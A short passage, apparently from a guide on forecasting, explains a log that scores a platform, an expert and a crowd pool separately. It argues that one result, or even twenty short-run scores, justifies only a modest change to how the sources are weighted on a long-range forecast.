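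The log records separate scores for the platform, the expert and the pool, so you can eventually judge whether the weights were sensible. In the invented entry, the expert did better on the time-horizon question, but one result is a poor reason to change the weights. Sarma and colleagues note that weighting forecasters by their track records can substantially improve accuracy on short-run questions, but that nobody has yet worked out how to extend this to long-range ones. Even 20 short-run scores would justify only a modest change to the weights on a forecast for 2028.
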